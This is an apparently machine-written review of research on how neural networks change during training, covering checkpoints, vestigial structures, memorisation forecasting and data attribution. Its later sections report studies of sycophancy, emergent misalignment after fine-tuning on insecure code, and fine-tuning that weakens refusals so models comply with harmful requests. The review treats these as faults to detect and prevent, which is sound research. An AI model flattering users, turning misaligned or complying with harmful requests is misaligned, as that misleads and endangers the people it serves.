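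Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, used this design to find out when random variation stops having a large effect on the outcome. They copied an image network at step k and trained the copies on the same images, but in different random orders and with different random alterations. They then tested networks along the straight line between the two sets of final weights:

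W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, with α between 0 and 1.

The *error barrier* is the highest error on this line minus the average error of the two trained networks. If the networks have errors of 8% and 10% and the error peaks at 60% between them, the barrier is 51 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues considered a network stable if the barrier was below two percentage points.

When Frankle and colleagues forked the larger networks before any training, the error for weights between those of the two trained copies rose to the level of random guessing. Forking later removed this rise in error. ResNet-20, a small image network, had to train for 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, before the fork, while the larger ResNet-50 needed 20% of training. Later forks also leave the copies less time to move apart, so the researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with a full-length training run after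 each fork and got the same results.

Stability means only that different random choices no longer lead to separate regions of low error. The network may not have acquired its abilities yet. Barez and colleagues add that two networks with no barrier between them may still use different mechanisms. A barrier is also imperfect evidence of different mechanisms, because it can appear between networks with the same hidden units in a different order.

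Researchers can also vary when they disturb training. Barez and colleagues cite work by Achille and colleagues in which degraded data early in training caused permanent deficits, while the same degradation later did not. The early period in which such damage is permanent is called a *critical learning period*. These experiments show that early data can have effects that later training doesn't repair, but they don't identify which mechanism failed to form.

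Chen and colleagues studied a known mechanism in BERT, using a penalty to suppress syntactic attention from the start of training and lifting it at different steps. Syntactic attention appeared sooner and more strongly than usual after brief suppression, but never had its usual sharp rise after long suppression. The models performed worst when the penalty ended during another improvement, at around step 6,000. Models whose penalty ended later also had less time to recover by step 100,000, so they compared each model again 50,000 steps after its penalty ended and found the same pattern.

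Changing the training data during only one window can also test whether particular examples triggered a transition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) altered the training examples between steps 1,400 and 1,500, while induction heads were forming. Influential examples from earlier or later in training also promoted the heads, and masking 95% of the examples in the window did not stop the heads from developing. A few special examples in that window are therefore unlikely to have caused the transition, although the model may have needed what it had learned before step 1,400.

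These designs exclude different explanations:

| Design | What it can rule out | What it cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Closely spaced checkpoints | The ability appeared before the measured change | A shared cause, or a mechanism with no effect |
| Ablation of the finished network | The network works equally well without the component | The ability arose in another way; if ablation does no harm, other components may be compensating |
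| A changed architecture or loss | The mechanism and the ability coincided by chance, if both respond as predicted | Side effects of the change |
| Clamping | The remaining parts are slow to learn even when the others work | A different route to the ability in ordinary training |
| Forked runs | Different histories before the fork explain the result | Side effects of the change, or chance if there are too few continuations |

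Combining these methods would give a stronger test. Researchers could fork a training run just before a mechanism forms and block the mechanism in several continuations. As controls, they could disturb a similar component by the same amount in some of the other continuations and leave the rest alone. They could then lift the block in some of the blocked continuations and check whether the ability returns with the mechanism. They would need to know which mechanism to block and roughly when it forms, which would usually require first analysing a finished network and its checkpoints.

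## What does training history show that the finished network hides?

Saphra worries mainly that researchers who analyze only the final network assume it needs every striking structure they find. In her essay for The Gradient, she called this "interpretability creationism" and drew other explanations from evolutionary biology. A structure may have lost its function during training and become vestigial, like the human tailbone, or it may be a side effect that never had a function. It may also have been a precondition for something else, as sensitivity to light was for the eye, or have held back a competing structure.

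In a later essay, *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra writes that ablation can also make a structure look less important than it was. A network may need a structure to reach its final solution and then stop using it, much as a species might need webbing for gliding before it can evolve wings. Removing the structure from the finished network would do no harm, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that it had never mattered.

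Saphra's main example is syntactic attention, where two kinds of evidence from finished networks disagreed. Pruning the heads that track grammar had damaged a model more than pruning other heads. But Chen and colleagues found that models with more syntactic attention did no better across the 25 MultiBERTs runs. Saphra suggests that the runs may differ too little for an effect to show. Suppressing syntactic attention during training gave much clearer evidence.

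Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, distinguish between asking why a model gave a certain output and asking why it developed the behaviour at all. An explanation of the training process can apply to every model the process produces, whereas an explanation of one set of weights may not apply to any other model. They argue that if "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" is true of one training run and false of the next, it describes an accident of the first run, and a scientific theory needs a description that holds across runs.

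### The objection from the present weights

A network's computation depends only on its present weights, however it was trained. A sceptic can add that many of Saphra's examples show only that the tests were poor. Researchers need a gentler intervention if an ablation misleads by putting the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, and they should remove neurons together if several do the same job. Training history can also mislead researchers into assuming that an attention head still does what it did at step 2,000.

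The objection is right about what the network does now. Earlier checkpoints can suggest what to test and make some explanations less plausible, but the test has to be run on the finished network. In one of Saphra's examples, some language models give similar representations to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. This might mean that the model uses grammar, or only that phrases like "football match" are common. Saphra favours grammar for some models, partly because they learn long-distance links more easily when they can build them on short, familiar phrases. That is a good reason to take the hypothesis seriously, but a more direct test of the finished model would use sentences in which the grammatically linked words rarely occur together.

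The objection does not apply to questions about how a structure arose, what the network did earlier in training, or whether the same thing would happen in another run. The two linear networks that learned their modes in opposite orders ended with identical weights, so no test of those weights could recover the order. Finished networks sometimes do show traces of their training. For example, noise removed the Rumelhart network's most recently learned distinctions first. But a researcher needs to know something about the training from another source to recognise such a pattern as a trace of it.

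### Neurons that respond to one class

Many neurons in image classifiers respond mainly to one class, such as cats. Researchers measure this with a *selectivity index*,

SI = (a − b) / (a + b),

where a is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and b is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. It is easy to assume that a classifier needs neurons like this, but ablation studies gave conflicting results. Some found that removing highly selective neurons did no more harm than removing others, while one found that selectivity seemed useful when several neurons were removed together.

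Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argued that ablation could not settle whether networks need to learn selective neurons, because it removes a neuron from a network that developed with that neuron in place. They changed the training loss instead:

L = L_class + λS,

where L_class is the ordinary classification loss, S is the average selectivity across the network and λ is the strength of the penalty. They trained ResNet18, a small image network, on a reduced version of the ImageNet photo collection, with 20 seeds for each setting. A penalty of strength 1 lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and *raised* test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. At strength 3, selectivity was down to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as with no penalty. Only stronger penalties did harm. In another network, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20 and lost only two percentage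 points of accuracy.

The networks might have spread their selectivity over combinations of neurons. Leavitt and Morcos checked by searching for the weighted combinations with the highest selectivity. These also became less selective as the penalty increased, so the networks had not simply rotated the same information into other directions.

If selective neurons are mostly unnecessary, why do networks develop them? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger network, ResNet-50, through 90 epochs on the full ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply throughout the network in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last block.

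They then applied a penalty of strength 20 to the early and middle layers, starting at different times. Accuracy fell clearly when the penalty began at epoch 0, but hardly at all when it began between epochs 1 and 5. A penalty of strength 1 made little difference even from the start. These results help to explain an apparent conflict with Saphra's remark in Quanta Magazine that networks do better when researchers prevent selective neurons from developing. Her remark holds for mild penalties in ResNet-18, but strong suppression from the first epoch harmed both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

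Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in the early and middle layers are left over from a brief period when the network needed them. The evidence for that earlier need is mixed. Removing selective neurons did more damage in the first epochs than later, but at every epoch it did less damage than removing neurons at random. A selectivity penalty of strength 20 might also disrupt a barely trained network for reasons largely unrelated to selectivity, and an equally strong penalty on some unrelated property would have been a useful control. When they lifted the penalty after the first few epochs, the network recovered over 20 or more epochs, so missing the early peak in selectivity did no permanent damage.

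Calling the selective neurons vestigial means that they mattered early in training and matter little now. The finished network is enough to test whether they matter now. In the finished ResNet-50, removing the most selective neurons from the early and middle layers did less harm than removing random ones, while in the last block it did more. Testing whether they mattered earlier requires checkpoints, because the finished network can't show that selectivity peaked in the first epoch or that penalizing it would do far more harm at epoch 0 than at epoch 1.

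### Abilities that appear and then fade

An ability can disappear while the training loss is still falling. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers on images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images and then a ninth for the model to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from the context. Each class always had the same label, so the model could also memorise the labels in its weights. Both strategies gave the right answer on the training data.

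Two tests distinguished using the context from using memory. One reassigned the labels at random for each input, so only the context could help. The other removed all matching examples from the context, so only memory could help. The model first learned to use the context. With much longer training, its score on the context test fell while its score on the memory test slowly rose, and the training loss kept going down. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps, whereas earlier work with the same settings had stopped after 500,000, before the model's ability to use the context had peaked.

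The ability to use context faded at a rate that did not depend much on the number of layers, but wider models lost it more slowly. This could mean that memorising labels and using context compete for space in the residual stream, or just that wider models are better at using context. To separate these explanations, Singh and colleagues trained models on data that only one of the two strategies could solve. Extra width consistently helped with memorising but did not consistently help with using context, which favours the competition explanation. When they added regularisation that keeps the weights small, at suitable strengths, the ability to use context lasted to the end of training and the memorised labels faded instead.

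*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) complicates this account by reporting that the strategies help each other as well as compete. When the image to be labelled exactly matched one in the context, the model no longer came to rely mainly on its weights in the long run, and it kept its ability to learn from context. This fits an earlier suggestion by Singh and colleagues that attention can match similar images only imperfectly, so memorising remains useful.

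The models were small and trained on an artificial task, and the 2023 experiments used only two seeds per setting. Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and they note that natural language has properties that delay the fading, such as many rare words. Still, the experiments show that an ability can disappear while the loss falls. Testing the final model would correctly show that it no longer relies on the context, but a researcher would need the checkpoints or a new run to find out that it once did.

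### A detour through a general solution

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a case in which the competing solutions have exact formulas. The task is the in-context linear regression described earlier, where a model sees pairs of x and y and has to predict the next y. Here, though, the hidden linear rules came from a fixed set of M rules, t₁ to t_M, and each rule is a list of coefficients. The best strategy for this training set is to memorise all M rules and average them, giving each rule a weight proportional to

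exp(−E / 2σ²),

where E is the rule's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, set at 0.125. If one rule has an error of 0.25 and another an error of 1, the first gets about 20 times as much weight.

The alternative is *ridge regression*, which estimates a new rule from the examples alone:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The rows of X are the example inputs, y lists their outputs and I is the identity matrix. This method never uses the memorised set, so it also works on rules absent from the model's training data. As M grows, the two methods give increasingly similar answers.

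Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sets of 1 to 32,768 rules, and on an unlimited supply of rules.

| Rules in the training set | Path during training | Behaviour at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Very few | Straight towards memorised rules | Memorised rules |
| 16 to 128 | Towards ridge regression, then away from it | Memorised rules |
| 182 or 256 | Towards ridge regression, then partly away | Between the two |
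| 362 or more | Straight towards ridge regression | Ridge regression |

Carroll and colleagues plotted these paths by running the same 512 sequences through every checkpoint of every model, recording the predictions and reducing them to two dimensions. They compared outputs rather than hidden activations, so they did not have to match directions between networks. However, the plot describes only behaviour, and they say it is unclear whether the transformers faithfully carry out either formula internally. The two dimensions account for only 27.5% of the variation, though the losses on new rules show the same detour.

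Carroll and colleagues explain this with the trade-off between loss and complexity from singular learning theory. Ridge regression is less accurate on the training rules, but it can be simpler than remembering dozens of them, so training would favour it at first and the memorised rules later. To check this, they estimated the LLC of the finished models. It rose with the number of memorised rules and passed the value for ridge regression at about the point where the detours began. The last row of the table is hard to explain with the theory, which implies that memorisation should always replace ridge regression eventually. Models with 362 or more rules never left ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether they stopped training too early, the models were too small, or ordinary training differs from the Bayesian learning that the theory describes.

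A test on unfamiliar rules would identify the final behaviour in every row without checkpoints. It would not distinguish a memorising model that took the detour from one that went straight to memorising. However, the LLC check also used finished models, and its result is consistent with the detours. If the theory became precise enough, researchers might be able to predict some lost solutions from final networks alone, but they would still need checkpoints to check the predictions.

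### Heads that take on a different job

A transformer component can also take on a new function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose outputs encode which task the examples in a prompt illustrate. To find these heads, researchers average a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capital cities, and insert the average into prompts whose answers have been shuffled among the questions. If this raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15.

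Yin and Steinhardt tested 12 finished models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on 19 tasks, giving ten worked examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Some heads score highly on both measures, so the researchers repeated the test while sparing the top 2% of the other type. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, but removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. By contrast, the in-context learning score that Olsson and colleagues used, which compares losses early and late in a text, depended more on induction heads in all but the smallest models.

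This part of the study corrected a common belief about what finished models rely on, without using training history. The checkpoints showed that in seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the later function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

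Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to function-vector heads. Alternatively, the heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is divided among more uses. They favour the first explanation because function-vector heads with low induction scores are important too, which would be odd if the mechanism depended on combining both jobs. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so not every head needs to pass through an induction stage. The study used only eight checkpoints per model, too few to follow the change closely.

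Şahin and colleagues' model had fewer and weaker induction heads than an ordinary one but did about as well on tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. A strict dependence on induction heads therefore seems unlikely, although the weak heads that remained may have been enough. A more direct test would be to block induction in particular heads and check whether those heads still acquire function-vector scores.

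Biderman and colleagues cite this work as evidence that models rely less on induction heads once they have memorised each task in their weights. In Yin and Steinhardt's explanation, models still work out the task from the examples in the prompt, but they use function-vector heads instead of induction heads to do it.

The finished models contained a hint of this history. In most of them, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than about 90% to 95% of all heads. But the same pattern could appear if induction heads and function-vector heads shared a function and neither type had developed from the other. A better ablation of the final model would not distinguish between these explanations.

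### The same algorithm with different parts

A mechanism can also stay much the same while its components change. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits at every public checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one of their four tasks, the model read a sentence that mentioned John and Mary, then mentioned John again as the giver of a drink, and stopped just before the recipient's name. The model should prefer "Mary", which it can do by suppressing the repeated name and copying the other one.

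For each checkpoint, researchers scored the connections between components by estimating how much the loss would change if they replaced the signal with one from a sentence where the right answer was "John". They then looked for the circuit, the smallest set of high-scoring connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The heads that copy the right name appeared after about 2 to 8 billion tokens, just before or during the rise in performance. Later, some heads weakened or stopped performing their functions, but performance on the task did not fall because other heads had taken over. The overall algorithm remained the same. Circuits in larger models were generally more stable, though their parts could still change considerably late in training.

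Some of this turnover could come from the search itself. If two connections are almost equally important, a tiny change in their scores can move one into the circuit and the other out. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 sentences for the task with names, so repeating the search at one checkpoint with different sentences would show how much the set of connections in the circuit varies even when the network is unchanged.

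If finished networks trained from different seeds use different heads for the same algorithm, a researcher already knows that the algorithm is a better description than a list of heads. But the researcher can't tell from finished networks whether heads were replaced *within* one run. This matters to anyone who wants to reuse a circuit analysis after more training, since the network may still use the algorithm but carry it out with different heads.

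### When prominent features are not the important ones

Features that a network learns earlier or more easily can also take up more of its representation than other features it uses just as much (Lampinen et al., 2024). Biderman and colleagues review evidence that networks tend to learn simple statistics first. Image classifiers learn differences between class averages before they learn how pixels vary together, and language models' predictions resemble the frequencies of single words first, then of pairs, then of triples.

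Distances between items, CKA and principal components can exaggerate a property's importance. Suppose a network has to output two independent properties, A and B, each equal to +1 or −1. Its hidden representation is (3A, B), and the output layer multiplies the first number by ⅓ and the second by 1. Both properties reach the output at the same strength, but A accounts for 90% of the variance in the hidden layer, so all three methods would make A look far more important than B.

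In this example, a better test of the finished network is enough to reveal the mismatch. Replacing either number with its average, zero, would make the network lose one property completely and keep the other, so the two ablations would do equal damage. Li and colleagues found a more extreme mismatch in a real model, where removing the ten strongest directions did not lower its score on a science test. Researchers who use distances to study semantic structure should therefore check those distances against ablations or output weights, whether or not they have checkpoints.

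A might be larger because the network learned it first, because it is easier to compute, or because it started with larger weights. Checkpoints would show which property the network learned first, but not whether the order caused the difference. To test that, researchers would have to train the network on B before A and see whether B became larger. The answer may depend on the kind of network, since learning order had no effect on the final representation in the linear networks with small, balanced starting weights.

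### Would the same thing happen again?

One finished network cannot show whether a structure would return in a new run, because that depends on the training process, but comparing many finished networks sometimes can. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra argues for using random variation as a natural experiment. If a structure and a behaviour are correlated across many seeds while everything else stays fixed, they are probably linked. Biderman and colleagues describe a study that trained hundreds of small models and found such links between attention patterns and how the models handled unfamiliar inputs. This method needs repeated runs, but not necessarily their intermediate checkpoints. It can also miss a real effect, as it may have done for syntactic attention in the 25 MultiBERTs.

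Sometimes even a large set of final networks is ambiguous. In The Gradient, Saphra describes how she and her co-authors fine-tuned text classifiers with different seeds and found that the models fell into distinct clusters, which generalised in different ways. They suspected that the runs had become trapped in separate regions of the loss surface. But one cluster might just have contained slower runs that would eventually have reached the other, and they could not rule this out from the final networks alone. Intermediate checkpoints showed that the models at the centre of each cluster became more strongly connected to it as training went on, which supported their suspicion. Some of the other models did move to the better cluster, so those runs had just been slower.

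## Can tracking representations warn about or steer current models?

If a mechanism forms before the behaviour it supports, developers could use checkpoints to catch a fault while they can still change the training run. But Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all the evidence that internal changes come first is retrospective. Researchers find a mechanism in a finished network, then check the saved checkpoints to see when it began. The progress measures for grokking, for example, depended on the finished network's key frequencies, so nobody could have used them as a warning during that run.

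To test a warning prospectively, researchers would have to fix the measure, threshold and prediction before the run. They might predict, for example, that accuracy on repeated sequences will pass 50% within 2,000 steps of a head's induction score reaching 0.3. They would then count false alarms and missed events over several runs, since one run might be unusual. They would also need to compare the warning with a simpler one based on the loss or test scores, because an internal measure is worth the extra work only if its warnings come earlier or are more accurate.

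### Forecasting memorised text

Researchers have come closest to this kind of test with memorisation. Language models can reproduce passages of their training data word for word, including personal information. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) asked whether a developer could predict which passages a model will memorise before training it in full. They counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They used the passages memorised by a partly trained copy or a smaller model as the forecast for the final model.

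*Precision* is the share of predicted passages that the final model did memorise, and *recall* is the share of its memorised passages that were predicted. Recall matters more here, because a false alarm wastes only a trial run that used little compute, while a miss can lead to a model that took a lot of compute to train and leaks private data. The next table gives the results for Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model. The compute figures assume, as Biderman and colleagues do, that compute is proportional to parameters times tokens.

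| Basis of the forecast | Share of full training cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-billion model, fully trained | 12% | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 12-billion model, early checkpoint | 16% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 2.8-billion model, fully trained | 23% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| 12-billion model, later checkpoint | 30% | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 6.9-billion model, fully trained | 58% | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 12-billion model, checkpoint past halfway | 58% | 0.91 | 0.71 |

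A passage memorised at an early checkpoint will probably stay memorised, but the early checkpoint missed half of the passages that the final model memorised. Smaller models identified more of them with similar compute. An earlier draft of the work reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues still cites the work as evidence that checkpoints predict memorisation better than smaller models do, but the corrected figures don't support that claim.

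The researchers made these forecasts after the training runs had finished, but knowing the outcome gave them little advantage because the rule had nothing to tune. The rule is also based only on behaviour, since it compares the model's output with the training text and doesn't use hidden representations.

Dentan, Buscaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification*, did use hidden representations. They fine-tuned three models with seven billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and paused when the median training loss had fallen by 95%. For each training example, they took the last token's representation x and measured how well it fitted the correct answer y:

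PSMI(x, y) = average over random directions θ of ln [p(θ·x | y) / p(θ·x)].

If x's position along a direction is twice as common among examples with answer y as among all examples, that direction contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the score. If it is half as common, the direction contributes −0.69. A score of zero or less suggests that the representation doesn't explain the answer, so the model will probably have to memorise the example. In a simplified setting, Dentan and colleagues proved that the average score is zero for outliers with random labels and positive for other examples, so they could use zero as the threshold without tuning it.

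To check the forecasts, they trained 100 extra models on different samples of the data and used them to estimate how strongly each example had affected the final model. On average, the threshold caught 65.8% of the memorised examples and wrongly flagged 23.3% of the others. The model had not yet memorised these examples when training paused, so a developer could still have removed them.

These rates would produce many false alarms, because memorisation is rare. In one of the five experiments, the model memorised 2.8% of the examples, or 28 in every 1,000. If the average rates applied there, the method would catch about 18 of those 28 and wrongly flag about 226 others. That may be acceptable for a privacy check, but not for automatically deleting data.

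The representation also offered little improvement over the ordinary loss. In one experiment, the two measures scored 77.6% and 77.2%, where 50% is chance. The representation's main advantage is its ready-made threshold. Dentan and colleagues also applied the method unchanged to an image network, pausing training at epoch 4 of 300, and it worked even better. The image experiment is closer to a prospective test than the language-model experiments, which had helped them choose when to pause.

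Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for an earlier signal in Pythia's gradients. They measured, for example, how closely the weight change from training on a passage matched the direction that would most reduce the loss on that passage. The match was closer for passages that the final model memorised. They then trained a simple classifier on 128 passages, half of them memorised. At step 10,000 of the one-billion-parameter model, the classifier was correct on 84.4% of new passages using the loss alone and 90.6% with the gradient measures added. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the figures were 77.3% and 88.3%.

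The gap in the smaller model is only eight passages, but the larger model's wider gap is more encouraging. But the researchers trained the classifier on passages whose outcome they already knew, and nobody would have those labels at step 10,000 of a new run. A prospective test would require training the classifier on one run and applying it to another, with far fewer than half of the passages memorised.

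### Following a trait with a persona vector

Fine-tuning runs can be as short as a few dozen steps, so researchers can afford to save and test many checkpoints. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025 to track traits such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right. A persona vector is a direction in activation space. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one:

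1. Write one instruction that calls for the trait and another that calls for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under each instruction.
3. Use a second model to score the answers, and keep only coherent ones that show the intended behaviour.
4. Average the residual-stream activations over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for each instruction, and subtract: v = h̄₊ − h̄₋.

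Suppose a model has two activations instead of thousands, and they average (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it, so the difference, v, is (2, 0). If fine-tuning shifts the model's average activations on ordinary questions from (1.2, 1) to (2.0, 1.4), the average has moved 0.8 in the direction of v, which is a sign that the trait is growing. Adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

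Barez and colleagues report that personality changes during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along the matching vector. This correlation supports using the vector to measure personality changes, but it doesn't show that the movement comes before the change in behaviour. Researchers can get an earlier warning by measuring the training examples along the vector before fine-tuning begins. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that this can catch harmful examples that ordinary content filters miss.

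The same vector can limit how much of an unwanted trait a model learns. In *preventative steering*, researchers add the trait's vector to the activations during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights need to change less to produce it.

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three models, fine-tuned on data that taught either sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed the trait they were taught in 89% to 100% of cases. The table gives the results at the strongest steering. "Harmful compliance" is how often the model complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test.

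| Model | Trait in the data | Trait expression with steering | Harmful compliance, without → with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Sycophancy | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Hallucination | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Sycophancy | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | Hallucination | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Sycophancy | 76% | 48% → 48% |
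| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | Hallucination | 70% | 91% → 6% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' response to harmful requests far more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was mostly welcome, but it would not have shown up in the trait score or a general knowledge test. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened the models' refusals, so the steering may largely have prevented that damage. Each result comes from a single run, so the small changes for sycophancy are hard to interpret.

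A persona vector is more useful for monitoring a model if it stays valid as the model changes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 pretraining checkpoints of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3, but they could still steer the finished chat model. Results were similar on Apertus, another open model.

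In these tests, the researchers took each vector from an early checkpoint and applied it to a much later model. The results show that the later model still responds to the direction, but not that movement along it would have predicted anything. The direction may also have formed before the method first detected it, because the method needs a model that can already write coherent text. Timing varied by trait too. The malice vector reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely started to work by the end of pretraining.

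### Can internal signals warn of emergent misalignment?

A model fine-tuned on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. If a clear internal change came before the bad behavior, developers could stop training in time to prevent it.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found no such precursor when it tracked the direction of weight changes and the size of gradients in models repeatedly fine-tuned into misalignment and back. Both measures sometimes showed local jumps, but these differed between phases of training and didn't reliably coincide with changes in behaviour. The representations drifted back and forth whether the model was getting better or worse. The misalignment also depended on seemingly minor properties of the training data, so a warning sign from one dataset might not apply to another.

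Signals from before fine-tuning look more promising. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used the original model's activations on the evaluation questions to predict its detailed alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which persona features in a fine-tuned model's activations predicted whether it would be misaligned. Neither result depends on a sudden internal change during fine-tuning. The first doesn't need fine-tuning checkpoints, although researchers still have to fit the predictor to models whose outcomes they know.

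Frequent behavioural tests may be enough for now. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes 40-step fine-tuning runs with a checkpoint every five steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code and how it behaved on an alignment test. On average, 93% of the learning on the task came before any misalignment. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early would have avoided the problem while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. A developer could stop early by running the alignment test at every checkpoint and returning to the previous one when the model fails. Such a test catches only misbehaviour that its questions provoke, so an internal warning would be most valuable when they provoke none.

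### Changing what the data rewards

Developers can also check the data for problems before training. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) did this for preference data, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one, by using sparse autoencoder features to find concepts that differ significantly between the two sets of answers. Each such concept is a guess about what a model will learn, including unintended habits. The paper found that training on Dolci, a public preference dataset, made a model easier to trick into giving harmful answers.

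Their methods for preventing unwanted learning follow from a standard result. If training maximises a reward r while keeping the model close to its starting point π₀, the best final model is

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β),

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and β sets how strongly training holds the model back. Suppose β is 1, a cheerful answer earns a reward of 2 and an equally good plain answer earns 1.5. Training then multiplies the odds of the cheerful answer over the plain one by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If a feature scores cheerfulness at 1 and 0 for the two answers, subtracting half that score from the reward makes the rewards equal, and training no longer favours cheerfulness.

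Bhalla and colleagues compared this correction with three alternatives: removing the data that teaches the trait, steering activations towards the trait during training, and training with an instruction that asks for the trait, then removing the instruction. The last two work like preventative steering, because the model can produce the trait without changing its weights.

To test all four methods, the researchers rewrote 5% of the training data so that Llama 3.1 would learn traits such as overconfidence and formality. Every method substantially reduced the traits overall, though removing individual tokens was less reliable for traits that spread through a whole answer. The researchers knew which traits they had planted, so this test is easier than finding and removing an unknown fault. The work also examines data before training rather than representations during it. Developers who want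 to prevent a fault may do better to examine the data, since they can act before the model learns it.

### Tracing a stage back to its data

The effect of a training example can depend on when the network sees it. Most methods for estimating an example's influence give a single number for the whole run, which can hide opposite effects at different times. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, instead estimated influence at each checkpoint. They sampled weights near the checkpoint, as researchers do for the LLC, and calculated

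influence of example i on example j = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ),

where ℓᵢ and ℓⱼ are the losses on the two examples. If the losses rise and fall together, the influence is negative, meaning that more weight on example i would lower the loss on example j.

Singular learning theory predicts that influence should peak when the network switches between two solutions. If a share π of the probability is on the first solution, the switch adds a term proportional to π(1 − π) to the covariance. This factor is 0.25 halfway through the switch and 0.09 when 90% of the probability is on one solution. The peak should be highest for the examples on which the two solutions differ most, so those examples show what the network is learning at that point.

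Lee and colleagues tested how a training example's influence changes as a deep linear network learns a hierarchy of living things. Early on, training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals. Later, when the network was separating mammals from birds, training on the dog made learning about the sparrow harder. Retraining without the dog gave a curve similar to the estimated influence. Removing examples for a short period did the most damage when their estimated influence was at its peak. This is strong evidence because the researchers checked their estimates by changing the training data.

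In language models, Lee and colleagues found that the influence of tokens such as delimiters and parts of repeated sequences changed suddenly around known developmental stages. This finding is also retrospective, because it matches changes to stages that were already known. Removing the influential data may not stop a mechanism from forming, since the induction heads in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* developed despite heavy masking.

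Wang and Murfet (2026) propose a method called *patterning*, which starts with the internal structure they want and uses susceptibilities to work out which change in the data would encourage it. Susceptibilities describe only the effects of very small changes, so larger ones need their own tests. Those tests should also measure more than the intended structure, because changing data can have unexpected effects. For example, Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which deleting some personal information made a model memorise more of what remained.

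### Scale, cost and access

Barez and colleagues outline a system for acting on warnings during training. Developers would track a measure at each checkpoint, set an acceptable range in advance, change the training when the measure leaves that range, and test whether the change worked. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system does all of this at scale.

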